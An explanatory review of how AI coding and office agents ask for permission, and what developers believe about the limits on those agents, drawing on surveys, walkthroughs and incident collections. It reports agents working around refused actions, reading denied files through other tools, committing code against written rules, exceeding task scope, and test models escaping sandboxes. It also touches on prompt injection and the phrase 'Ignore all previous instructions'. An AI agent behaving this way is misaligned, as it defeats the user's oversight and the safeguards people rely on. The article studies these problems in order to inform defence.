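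Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own files. When it asked for permission to delete files in a folder, the dialog's warning led the researchers to expect that the permission would end when they began a new task. A new session did start without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history, and the permission was still in force when anyone reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently revoke the permission only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

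ChatGPT's agent mode controls a browser that runs remotely. The researchers found no permission settings for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail in it without asking for approval, although ChatGPT had required approval for Gmail in chat mode. A user who learned in chat mode that Gmail requires approval would therefore be wrong about agent mode. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) write that in some agentic browsers the agent "becomes" the user. A website may then have no reason to treat the agent's clicks differently from the user's.

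### The appearance of control

Michael and Roesner argue that these products give users less actual control, while asking for approval "creates the *appearance* of control". An approval prompt concerns a single action, but it also suggests that the agent will always ask before taking actions of that kind. A user who has been prompted about nine emails has reason to expect a prompt for the tenth. If the agent sends the tenth without asking, nothing on the screen corrects that expectation. A user who sees no prompt can't tell whether the agent did nothing that needed approval or whether something else approved the action.

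The products' descriptions encourage the same belief. Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* has the headings "You decide what Claude can access" and "Claude asks before acting". According to the text under the second heading, whether Claude asks depends on permission settings that the user has to enable.

Help pages from other companies don't make clear where enforcement happens either. Rentman, whose software manages rental equipment and crews, tells customers that under its "ask every time" setting Claude "must pause" and request approval before using the tool. Spendesk, which makes software for company spending, writes that claude.ai users generally approve a whole connector (an add-on that links the agent to an outside service) once, after which all its tools are available. Most connectors use a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out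 that this standard deliberately leaves authorisation to the application running the agent. The company that writes a connector therefore doesn't control when Claude asks for approval, and may describe it wrongly.

The walkthroughs examined software, so they cannot show how many users mistake apparent control for real control. That would take studies of users. Hidden checks can also make an agent stricter. ChatGPT refused to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the user had asked for that exact email. Michael and Roesner also count this as a loss of user control, though a less risky one. For containment, an unexpected approval is much more serious than an inconvenient refusal because it removes a safeguard the user was counting on.

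### When a click authorises more than it seems to

A well-timed permission prompt can still mislead users about what they are agreeing to. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang surveyed 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, published in the extended abstracts of the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking them. They also found a gap between the "interaction-level" authorisation that users select and the broader "system-level" authorisation that takes effect.

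For example, a user who is emailing a report to a colleague may choose "Always Allow" to avoid a second prompt. As *Options, Not Clicks* explains, that choice authorises all future emails, to any recipient and with any attachment. The harness stored a permission for the whole tool, although the user was thinking of only one message.

Similar words can also have different effects within one company's products. In Claude's Chrome extension, "Allow this action" covers a single action, according to Anthropic. In the workplace chat program Slack, Claude shows a prompt the first time a task needs one of the user's connectors. Clicking "Allow" starts the work in auto mode. Anthropic says Claude then uses the connectors as the task requires and checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive. A separate button reads "Allow with review". A user who clicks "Allow" out of habit leaves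 later decisions to the model, including what counts as sensitive.

In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran browsing agents on mock websites with cookie banners, which ask visitors whether a site may track them. An agent may answer the banner itself without the user knowing there was a decision to make. The website then receives a consent signal in the user's name. Better wording on the banner would not help, because the user never sees it.

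### What approval prompts display

Wang and colleagues studied many more products, in less depth. As of April 2026, they had catalogued 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, along with 59 papers and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 systems asked for approval while the agent was running, but the approval prompts differed widely in how much they displayed.

The barest permission prompts read something like "Allow this action?" and give no context. Wang and colleagues report this for the agent Manus and for ChatGPT's custom actions, and say it leaves users "essentially guessing". A more common design shows the raw command or tool call, which usually takes technical knowledge to judge. Google's Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when the agent requests wider permissions. For file edits, Claude Code shows a comparison of the old and new text, and the coding agent Devin does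 the same when it submits finished changes for review. Devin also asks users to approve a plan before it starts. GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary first and lets the user open more detail.

A file comparison shows every changed line but not what the program will do when it runs. A plan is easier to follow, but the user approves it before the exact commands exist. Wang and colleagues found that file edits and plans have the most informative displays, while most prompts in daily use are for single commands and show one line of text.

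All of these formats describe the action, but none inherently shows what would still limit it after the user approves. A prompt for a delete command could look the same whether the operating system confines the process to the project folder or the process can access the whole disk. Claude Code's "Bash command (unsandboxed)" title is a useful exception because it names the missing layer when the user is deciding. Adding a few similar words to other prompts would probably take little work, and it would help experts as much as beginners.

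Users also have trouble seeing the combined effect of their earlier approvals. Many products can remember an approval, and each remembered approval expands what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found no product that showed how far these permissions had grown during a session. They credit only Cursor's administrator policy and an agent called OpenClaw with a way to reduce them, although they acknowledge elsewhere that Claude Code users can narrow permissions by editing the settings. To do that, users have to remember that they granted permissions they may want to narrow.

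Ordinary users tend to write rules as plain-language instructions, while stricter kinds of rules require configuration files, programming or administrator rights. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. A plain-language rule is only a request to the agent, and nothing in its wording shows the user this.

This survey is based on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so it records what vendors say their products do. It would have counted "Needs approval" as an approval step without detecting that the prompt was missing. Wang and colleagues also write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. This fits poorly with Claude Code's auto mode, where the reviewing model decides whether many actions go ahead.

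### Have the products changed?

Walkthroughs can reveal behavior that documentation misses, but they show only what the software did on the days it was tested. All five agents are closed products, so the researchers could not inspect the code that made the decisions. They tested a few permissions over a few weeks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two OpenAI models. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and if the model did control when the prompt was skipped, a new model could change that behavior even if the menu stayed the same. The results for ChatGPT and Codex likewise describe early June 2026.

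Anthropic has changed part of what the researchers criticised in Cowork. The desktop app's 23 June update lets users delete Cowork sessions (Anthropic, 2026), which should prevent anyone from reopening an old session with its old permissions. The announcement doesn't mention permissions, however, and deletion is a clumsy substitute for a revoke button because the user loses the session too. On Anthropic's developer platform, old settings persist by design. Anthropic states that running sessions keep the tool configuration they started with, and that updates apply only to later sessions.

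An undated help page from Anthropic lists "Needs approval" among the settings for connectors. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, announce no change to that setting and no new way to revoke folder access. The company may have fixed either one without announcing it.

The connector setting now interacts with a visible choice of mode. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party training page, a connector set to "Needs approval" prompts the user in Manual mode. In *Claude*, a short set-up guide, Arne Hartherz warns that the same setting amounts to permission in auto mode. If both are right, users can now find out that a model may decide for them, but they have to read the two controls together. Neither source shows that Manual mode always prompts the user before an email draft is created. Someone would have to repeat the walkthrough to establish that.

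Two users may not have the same controls. On 16 September, Anthropic began merging the chatbot and Cowork into one product, and it warns that some steps in its instructions may look different for people who already have the new version. One user's accurate description of where the approval setting is and what it does may therefore be wrong for a colleague.

Administrators have had similar trouble with settings they had configured correctly. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in some organisations' desktop installations that made the app ignore an administrator's default policy for unlisted tools. Anthropic also fixed connectors that requested broader access than the administrator had set. On Windows, the card asking users to approve access to a folder had shown the folder's path in garbled characters, so even users who read it could not be sure which folder they were approving.

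## What do developers believe about their agents' limits?

Menus and dialogs leave out many of an agent's limits, so developers have to infer the rest. Salerno and colleagues give the most detailed account of how they do this. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries. Half were senior, and two thirds used Claude Code. The researchers turned recurring answers into options for a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the permission questions.

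### Claimed understanding

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they didn't. But almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, and note that people tend to overrate their own understanding. The format probably matters too, since it is easier to tick "full" on a form than to keep saying it when an interviewer asks what the agent does in the background.

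Interviewees were mostly confident about what they could see. One said they understood "only observable things" and not what happened internally. Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but not how the code editor was using them. Some were unsure how Claude Code decides when to request permission, a question closely related to where enforcement happens.

Developers form their beliefs about an agent's limits by checking its work. In the survey, 73.9% manually reviewed the agent's changes, 67.0% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check. These habits are sensible, but they don't show what the agent could have done, which is what containment restricts. If the logs show that an agent stayed inside the project folder all week, the operating system may have kept it there, or the agent may never have tried to leave.

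Of the 115 survey respondents, 62.6% also expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. Given how many claimed full understanding, at least 41 must have given both answers. The answers can be consistent, because someone may know how agents work in general and still distrust a particular report. But "full understanding" then can't include knowing what the agent is doing at a given moment. One interviewee found it impossible to tell what sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts) were doing. Another found individual permission messages clear, but lost track of the agent once permissions were bypassed.

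Developers seem aware of at least some of these gaps. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

### Has anyone checked these beliefs?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked developers which component would stop a particular command on their own machine and then checked their answers. Felt and colleagues ran a similar test with Android users, asking whether an app could send text messages and comparing the answers with the app's actual permissions. Without such a test for agents, what is known about developers' beliefs rests on self-report. Salerno and colleagues had no logs or direct observation to check their survey answers against, and those answers aren't always consistent.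 In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

Checking whether developers are right about their agents' limits would take some work, because someone would first have to establish where those limits are enforced. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, ran experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI because the documentation didn't show whether code or prompt text enforced certain boundaries. A developer could read that documentation carefully and still not know which of the two enforced them.

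The closest available evidence comes from complaints. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, searched the public issue trackers of the same three products and reconstructed 30 cases in which an agent or one of its controls did not behave as the person expected. People usually named an outcome they had counted on, such as seeing a list before anything was deleted. In 23 cases the expectation was based on something concrete, such as the documentation, a setting or an instruction the person had written. But people almost never said which of these the software would enforce.

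Yan sorted the cases by what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which component enforced it | 17 |
| The person relied on a written instruction as if something enforced it | 5 |
| The person didn't know that the agent or tool could do the thing at all | 5 |
| The person understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | 3 |

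In one of the 17, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. The harness loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, but the agent edited files through shell commands, so it never received the rules. Some users of Codex's desktop app had the opposite problem. They had chosen full access and turned approvals off, but the app still refused deletions they had explicitly authorised because a hidden policy overrode the visible setting.

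These cases show that experienced developers can be wrong about enforcement even when they have good reasons for their beliefs. The cases can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Yan coded everything alone and chose well-documented incidents, and people whose beliefs were right had less reason to file a complaint. No one asked the reporters to name an enforcement point, so some may have known it without mentioning it.

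### Settings, instructions and plans

Developers also try to limit agents before the work starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them at the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. They found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control** is setting limits before handing over a task, through the agent's settings and through written instructions.
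- **Co-planning** is working out a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces.
- **Real-time monitoring** is watching the agent work and stepping in.
- **Post hoc review** is checking and correcting the result.

A priori control is the closest of these to containment, but it combines two very different layers. One participant kept a deny list of things the agent should never delete, which the harness's code enforces. Another called the file of standing instructions "the most important asset", but those instructions work only if the model follows them. Some participants used the default settings without looking into them, and several felt they had little control over what an agent did.

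The survey by Salerno and colleagues has the same ambiguity. About half of the respondents (50.5%) said they constrain agents in advance, for example through configuration or skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. This could mean that they had technically blocked certain actions or that they had only told the agent not to take them. One interviewee spoke of "directories you can't touch" without saying what would happen if the agent touched one.

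A second study by the same Yan, *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), suggests that many such limits are only requests. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit the written rule. For example, a deny rule can block the exact command `rails credentials`, but Claude Code's permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't inspect the contents of a commit. The CLAUDE.md files don't show which rules have a matching control. The study didn't measure what developers believed, and some may have known the limits of their rules and installed a separate scanner for secrets.

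The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. But in the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. The difference may be due to the year between the studies, or to the earlier group delegating small tasks that left little to watch. The survey question may also explain it, since someone who occasionally interrupts an agent could still ignore it most of the time.

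The 17 developers used shortcuts to save effort when reviewing the agent's work afterward. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

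Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations. They are often reasonable for judging code but much less useful for judging containment. If an agent read a password file while producing a correct solution, the tests would still pass and the list of changed lines would look the same. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that developers who are careful with code are not always careful with an agent's actions.

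### What developers say they would allow

Salerno and colleagues asked which requests and circumstances make developers more or less willing to grant permission. The table shows the main answers from the 107 respondents. The `sudo` command runs another command with administrator rights.

| Request or circumstance | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
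| A controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| A tool or vendor the person trusts | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Safeguards that constrain risky actions | More likely to grant | 55.1% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
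| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root or `sudo` access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Most of the developers' reasoning is sound. Respondents judged each request by how much damage it could do and whether it made sense for the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

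Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but most would never let an agent see sensitive data. These answers are harder to reconcile, because an agent would see sensitive data by reading it. Claude Code runs some read-only commands without asking, so a developer who would "never grant" access to a password file may never be asked for permission. To protect the file, they would have to block it in the settings beforehand or keep it off the machine.

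### Counting on the sandbox

Three interviewees said they pay less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment because they rely on the sandbox around the agent. A participant in a study of *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that runs shell scripts without letting them change the real files, reacted similarly. They said the safe environment made them comfortable with "just wildly trying things", although they were normally very cautious because deletions are hard to undo.

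Watching an agent less closely can be reasonable when it runs in a sandbox, since sandboxes are largely meant to allow this. If a developer has confirmed that Codex's default sandbox is running with network access off, and has pushed the project to a remote server, skimming what the agent does inside the workspace risks little more than some lost work.

The same developer would be overtrusting the sandbox if they also skimmed the prompts. Codex's default prompts are mostly requests to leave the sandbox, and approving one removes the protection that made the developer relax. The three interviewees appear to understand this, since Salerno and colleagues describe them as giving agents more freedom within the workspace while requiring further approval outside it. It is unknown whether they read those requests more carefully.

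A sandbox may also cover less than its user thinks. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, doesn't cover the agent's own file tools. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) describes trying to keep an agent away from part of a physics program, and concludes that when either the sandbox or the permission rules block access to a file, this doesn't show that the other would block it too. A developer who sees the sandbox block a shell command has good evidence about shell commands, but none about the file tools.

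Sandboxes sometimes fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that internal OpenAI models escaped a test sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy (a relay for downloading software), and that a misconfigured sandbox let an internal Meta model reach the internet. These failures are a good reason to keep valuable credentials out of a sandbox. But a developer who relies on a safeguard that occasionally fails isn't overtrusting it if they have allowed for the failure.

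The 82.2% figure doesn't distinguish sound reliance from overtrust, because the survey didn't establish what respondents meant by a controlled environment. One person may have meant a sealed virtual machine, and another a project folder they had told the agent not to leave. Both would behave as if they were protected, but the operating system would stop the agent only in the first case.

### What does "deny" mean?

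An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode that should have required permission, and refused several of the agent's requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", said the interviewee, who called this bizarre.

The agent may have taken the forbidden action by another route, or it may have found a way to finish the task without it. Salerno and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had only the interviewee's account. The interviewee was bothered because they couldn't tell either.

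A user who refuses an agent's request can be rejecting one action or forbidding an aim. In an example from Salerno and colleagues, the user might mean that the agent may not open the password file, or that it should attempt nothing that requires the password. In the earlier deletion example, suppose the developer refuses `rm -rf build ../old-assets`. The agent might next request `rm -rf build`, which is what the developer wanted, or write a small script that deletes `old-assets`. Neither is the command the developer refused. The harness reliably blocks that command, but the developer's broader wish to leave the photographs alone reaches the agent only as text that the model has to interpret.

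Codex's code gives users two ways to refuse a command. A change titled *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests* describes "decline", after which the agent continues its turn, and "cancel", which interrupts the turn immediately. Cancelling gives the user a chance to explain their objection. Neither description mentions permanently barring the agent from pursuing the same aim.

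When Codex's automated reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives stricter guidance. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. OpenAI also says that Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row. Only this limit is enforced by ordinary code. The guidance forbids pursuing a goal, as the interviewee probably wanted to, but it works only if the model follows it.

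Claude Code's auto mode also redirects Claude to a different approach when an action is blocked. Anthropic explained at launch that if Claude keeps attempting actions that the reviewer blocks, the user eventually gets a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks. Users often want this, since an agent that gave up at every refusal would be nearly useless, but it will surprise a user who expects Claude to stop when an action is blocked.

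Researchers have proposed specifying how an agent should respond to a refusal. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the user choose among several responses, such as asking for the missing permission or suggesting a route that avoids the resource. But the choice is part of the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), so it too depends on the model following it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends telling the model, with every refusal, who refused and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It leaves open whether models retry a refused action in different words.

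The interviewee's suspicion was at least technically reasonable. *Ring-0 by Default* found in experiments that when an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a public report that Claude Code used another tool to read files in a credentials folder after a rule had denied the normal one. A developer who wants to prevent an outcome needs a barrier that covers every route to it. In the example, moving the photographs off the machine would work better than refusing ten different commands.

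### Inside the permissions, outside the task

An agent can do more than it was asked without evading a refusal. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the project's introductory document. Both agents acted within their permissions, but those permissions covered more than the task, so keeping to the task depended on the model alone.

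A sandbox can't fix this unless its boundary happens to match the task. A developer can open the agent in one project's folder, which takes little effort, or tell it the limits of the job, which may help but doesn't enforce them.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the effect of telling agents their limits. They gave coding agents harmless tasks in folders containing things the agents should leave alone, such as the only copy of some production passwords. Some prompts stated what the agent was authorised to do, and otherwise identical prompts did not. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. The researchers take this mainly as a warning that explicit statements can make a test too easy. It also gives developers a reason to spell out the scope, though the zero result doesn't mean that a statement can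 block an agent from overstepping.

### When does caution become undertrust?

Some developers rely on safeguards too little. In the survey, 22.4% preferred to be asked every time rather than give blanket permission. Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules and chose "ask" for most of them. Other developers do some tasks themselves instead of leaving them to the agent. One interviewee would install drivers and change system settings personally, and another preferred to do necessary deletions by hand.

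In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, one participant had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another was alarmed to realise, during the study's coding session, that the agent could run scripts on his computer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. That response is natural, although the mistake is evidence about the agent, not the sandbox around it.

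Developers who are too cautious mostly lose time and attention. The interviewee who read every request called it exhausting, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on approvals for folder access. The example is a vendor's success story, but the complaint matches what the interviewees said. An agent without write permission can still explain code and suggest changes, but it can't do most of what people use a coding agent for.

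Doing the work by hand can also remove a safeguard. The operating system may stop a sandboxed agent from deleting the wrong folder, but a developer who types the same command in an ordinary terminal doesn't have that protection. Developers know which folder they mean, so working by hand is probably a good choice for a single deletion, but a worse one for a long series of routine commands late in the day.

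Much of the caution is justified. Refusing to share sensitive data is sensible even with a perfect sandbox, because whatever the agent reads normally goes to the company that runs the model. Several interviewees worried about this, and one felt more comfortable when the model ran on the employer's own infrastructure. Refusing to give the agent `sudo` on a personal laptop also makes sense, because a command with administrator rights can change the protections themselves.

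Agents' behaviour also gives developers reason to be careful and to want agents to check with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects public reports, including several of Claude Code committing code without permission despite a written rule against it. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into overstepping, so everyday rates are probably lower, and the products differ in more than whether they ask.

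A developer may also understand the sandbox well and still stick with prompts to avoid the upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

The survey can't show how many refusals are undertrust, because the same answer can be right on one machine and needlessly restrictive on another. Salerno and colleagues note that some participants ruled out Git operations, although GitHub's coding agent can push only to a dedicated branch, not directly to the default one. Banning Git operations for that agent gives up convenient commits for little extra safety, but the same ban is a sensible precaution on a laptop where the agent holds a credential that can push to any branch.

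## How carefully do people approve agent actions, and does care fade with use?

Usage records are a useful check on what developers say about their habits. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%, and added that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic didn't give the sample or period for either approval rate, so the four-point rise may only reflect different users or a different way of counting.

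Anthropic accepts that most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. It still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

### The arithmetic of a high approval rate

Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve the rest, an approval rate of 99.5%, which is higher than the rate Anthropic finds worrying. A developer who approves everything without reading would have a rate of 100%, only half a percentage point higher.

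| Developer | Dangerous commands approved | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 5 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger, and is fussy | 0 of 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Misses every danger, and is fussy | 5 of 5 | 30 | 97% |

The two fussy developers have the same approval rate, although one is a very good safeguard and the other is useless. Most of their refusals have nothing to do with danger. They might refuse a command because it is slow or pointless, or because they would rather run it themselves. Unless more than 3% of the prompts were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would not prove that people let dangerous commands through, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that share.

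Codex's automated reviewer shows that a high approval rate is compatible with real checking. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. In tests on artificial dangerous cases, the same reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections. The evidence that it checks requests comes from these tests, since a program that approved everything would have had nearly the same approval rate in the snapshot.

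To learn whether people really review agent actions, researchers need to know how often reviewers refuse requests they should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also describes mixing faulty proposals in with real ones and blocking the faulty ones before they take effect. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved a planted dangerous command.

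Anthropic published approval rates but no response times, which would be easy to collect and which Akhawe and Felt used to study browser warnings. Very quick approval of a long command suggests that the developer didn't read it carefully. Slow approval is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the developer may have been in another window.

Judging whether people approve carelessly also requires deciding which requests they should have refused. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had reviewers label 125 agent actions, deliberately including a disproportionate number of difficult cases. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some approvals that look careless to one expert will therefore look fine to another.

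### Why do users reject so many plans?

The 39% rejection rate for plans at least shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything. But plans are easier to follow than shell commands, and they arrive while the developer is still thinking about what the work should be. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and may just be a way of getting a better one.

The two rejection rates are also hard to compare because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan has sixteen steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each one, the user will reject about 39% of such plans. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore arise even if users read each step of a plan no more closely than a single prompt. This calculation does not explain Anthropic's figure, because real plans vary in length and objections to one step often come with objections to the next.

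Some independent evidence suggests that the content of approval prompts matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often an unclear prompt leads to a bad approval.

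### Permissions granted in advance

Approval rates count only the prompts that still appear, and many users have set rules that reduce the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs scripts, such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice because an agent can write a script and then run it. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

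If the 5% and the 43% are both shares of all active users, then nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. An outside count by the security company UpGuard (2026) found fewer broad rules. Of 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, 14.5% allowed any Python script and 14.4% any Node script. But UpGuard counted files for individual projects rather than users, and a developer with five projects may have a broad rule in only one. Developers also normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so those who publish them may not be typical.

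UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files allowed the `rm` command with any arguments, while only 1.1% contained any deny rule. The second most common permission, in 29% of files, was for `find`, which searches folders but also has an option to run any other command on whatever it finds. UpGuard thinks many users don't realise this. That seems likely, although it can't be confirmed from the settings files alone.

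Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users also allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This groups developers who once turned off prompts for a harmless test command with those who have worked in bypass mode for months. A more striking finding is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run inside disposable containers, as Anthropic recommends, but the figure doesn't separate them from sessions on ordinary laptops.

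These settings are still better evidence of missing review than the approval rate is, because even an attentive user doesn't review commands that a rule has already approved. People can also misjudge when their own rules apply. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but it restores them when the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to Manual mode for closer control may therefore be letting the agent run any Python script without a check.

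### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. A developer who often approves web requests without close review but carefully checks every deletion would still count towards the 64%.

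The survey was too small to show whether developers who carefully review the code an agent generates also take more care in approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also leaves room for a sizeable difference in either direction.

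Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was still the most common safeguard in the survey, at 63%. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Surprisingly, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of worrying practices such as passwords written into generated code, often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. Heavy use could help explain the gap, since people who use agents more may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained, with the odds about 2.8 times as high in the aware group. But they couldn't adjust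 for workload or the kind of work people did, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

It is also unknown which came first. Some people may have been approving requests quickly before they learned about any incidents, perhaps by having one themselves. Some of the pattern could also come from people who tend to tick many boxes in a survey, and the group that knew of no incidents had only 46 members. Developers who follow security news may also be better at recognising which requests are safe, or may run their agents in sandboxes. The survey had no question about allow rules, so its results don't show how many of the risky requests reached the person.

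One habit did go with closer attention. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new files, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading passwords and other sensitive files
- using personal, customer or other protected data
- changing deployment or production settings
- running destructive commands or commands with administrator rights

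Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. This makes sense for a change to a settings file but is less convincing for reading a password, which changes no file and so produces no diff. A simpler explanation is that some people like to look at details and so inspect both diffs and commands. The finding is also only one of several. Developers who consulted documentation, which sounds equally careful, were more likely than others to approve the reading of sensitive files without close review.

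These findings all come from self-reports. Approving a familiar action without studying it can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

### Fading care, or a change in how people supervise?

None of these figures comes from following the same people over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest, comparing Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

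The first of two possible readings is that care fades as people get used to prompts, stop reading them and finally turn them off. Laboratory work on habituation makes this plausible, as do interviews by Salerno and colleagues, in which participants described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

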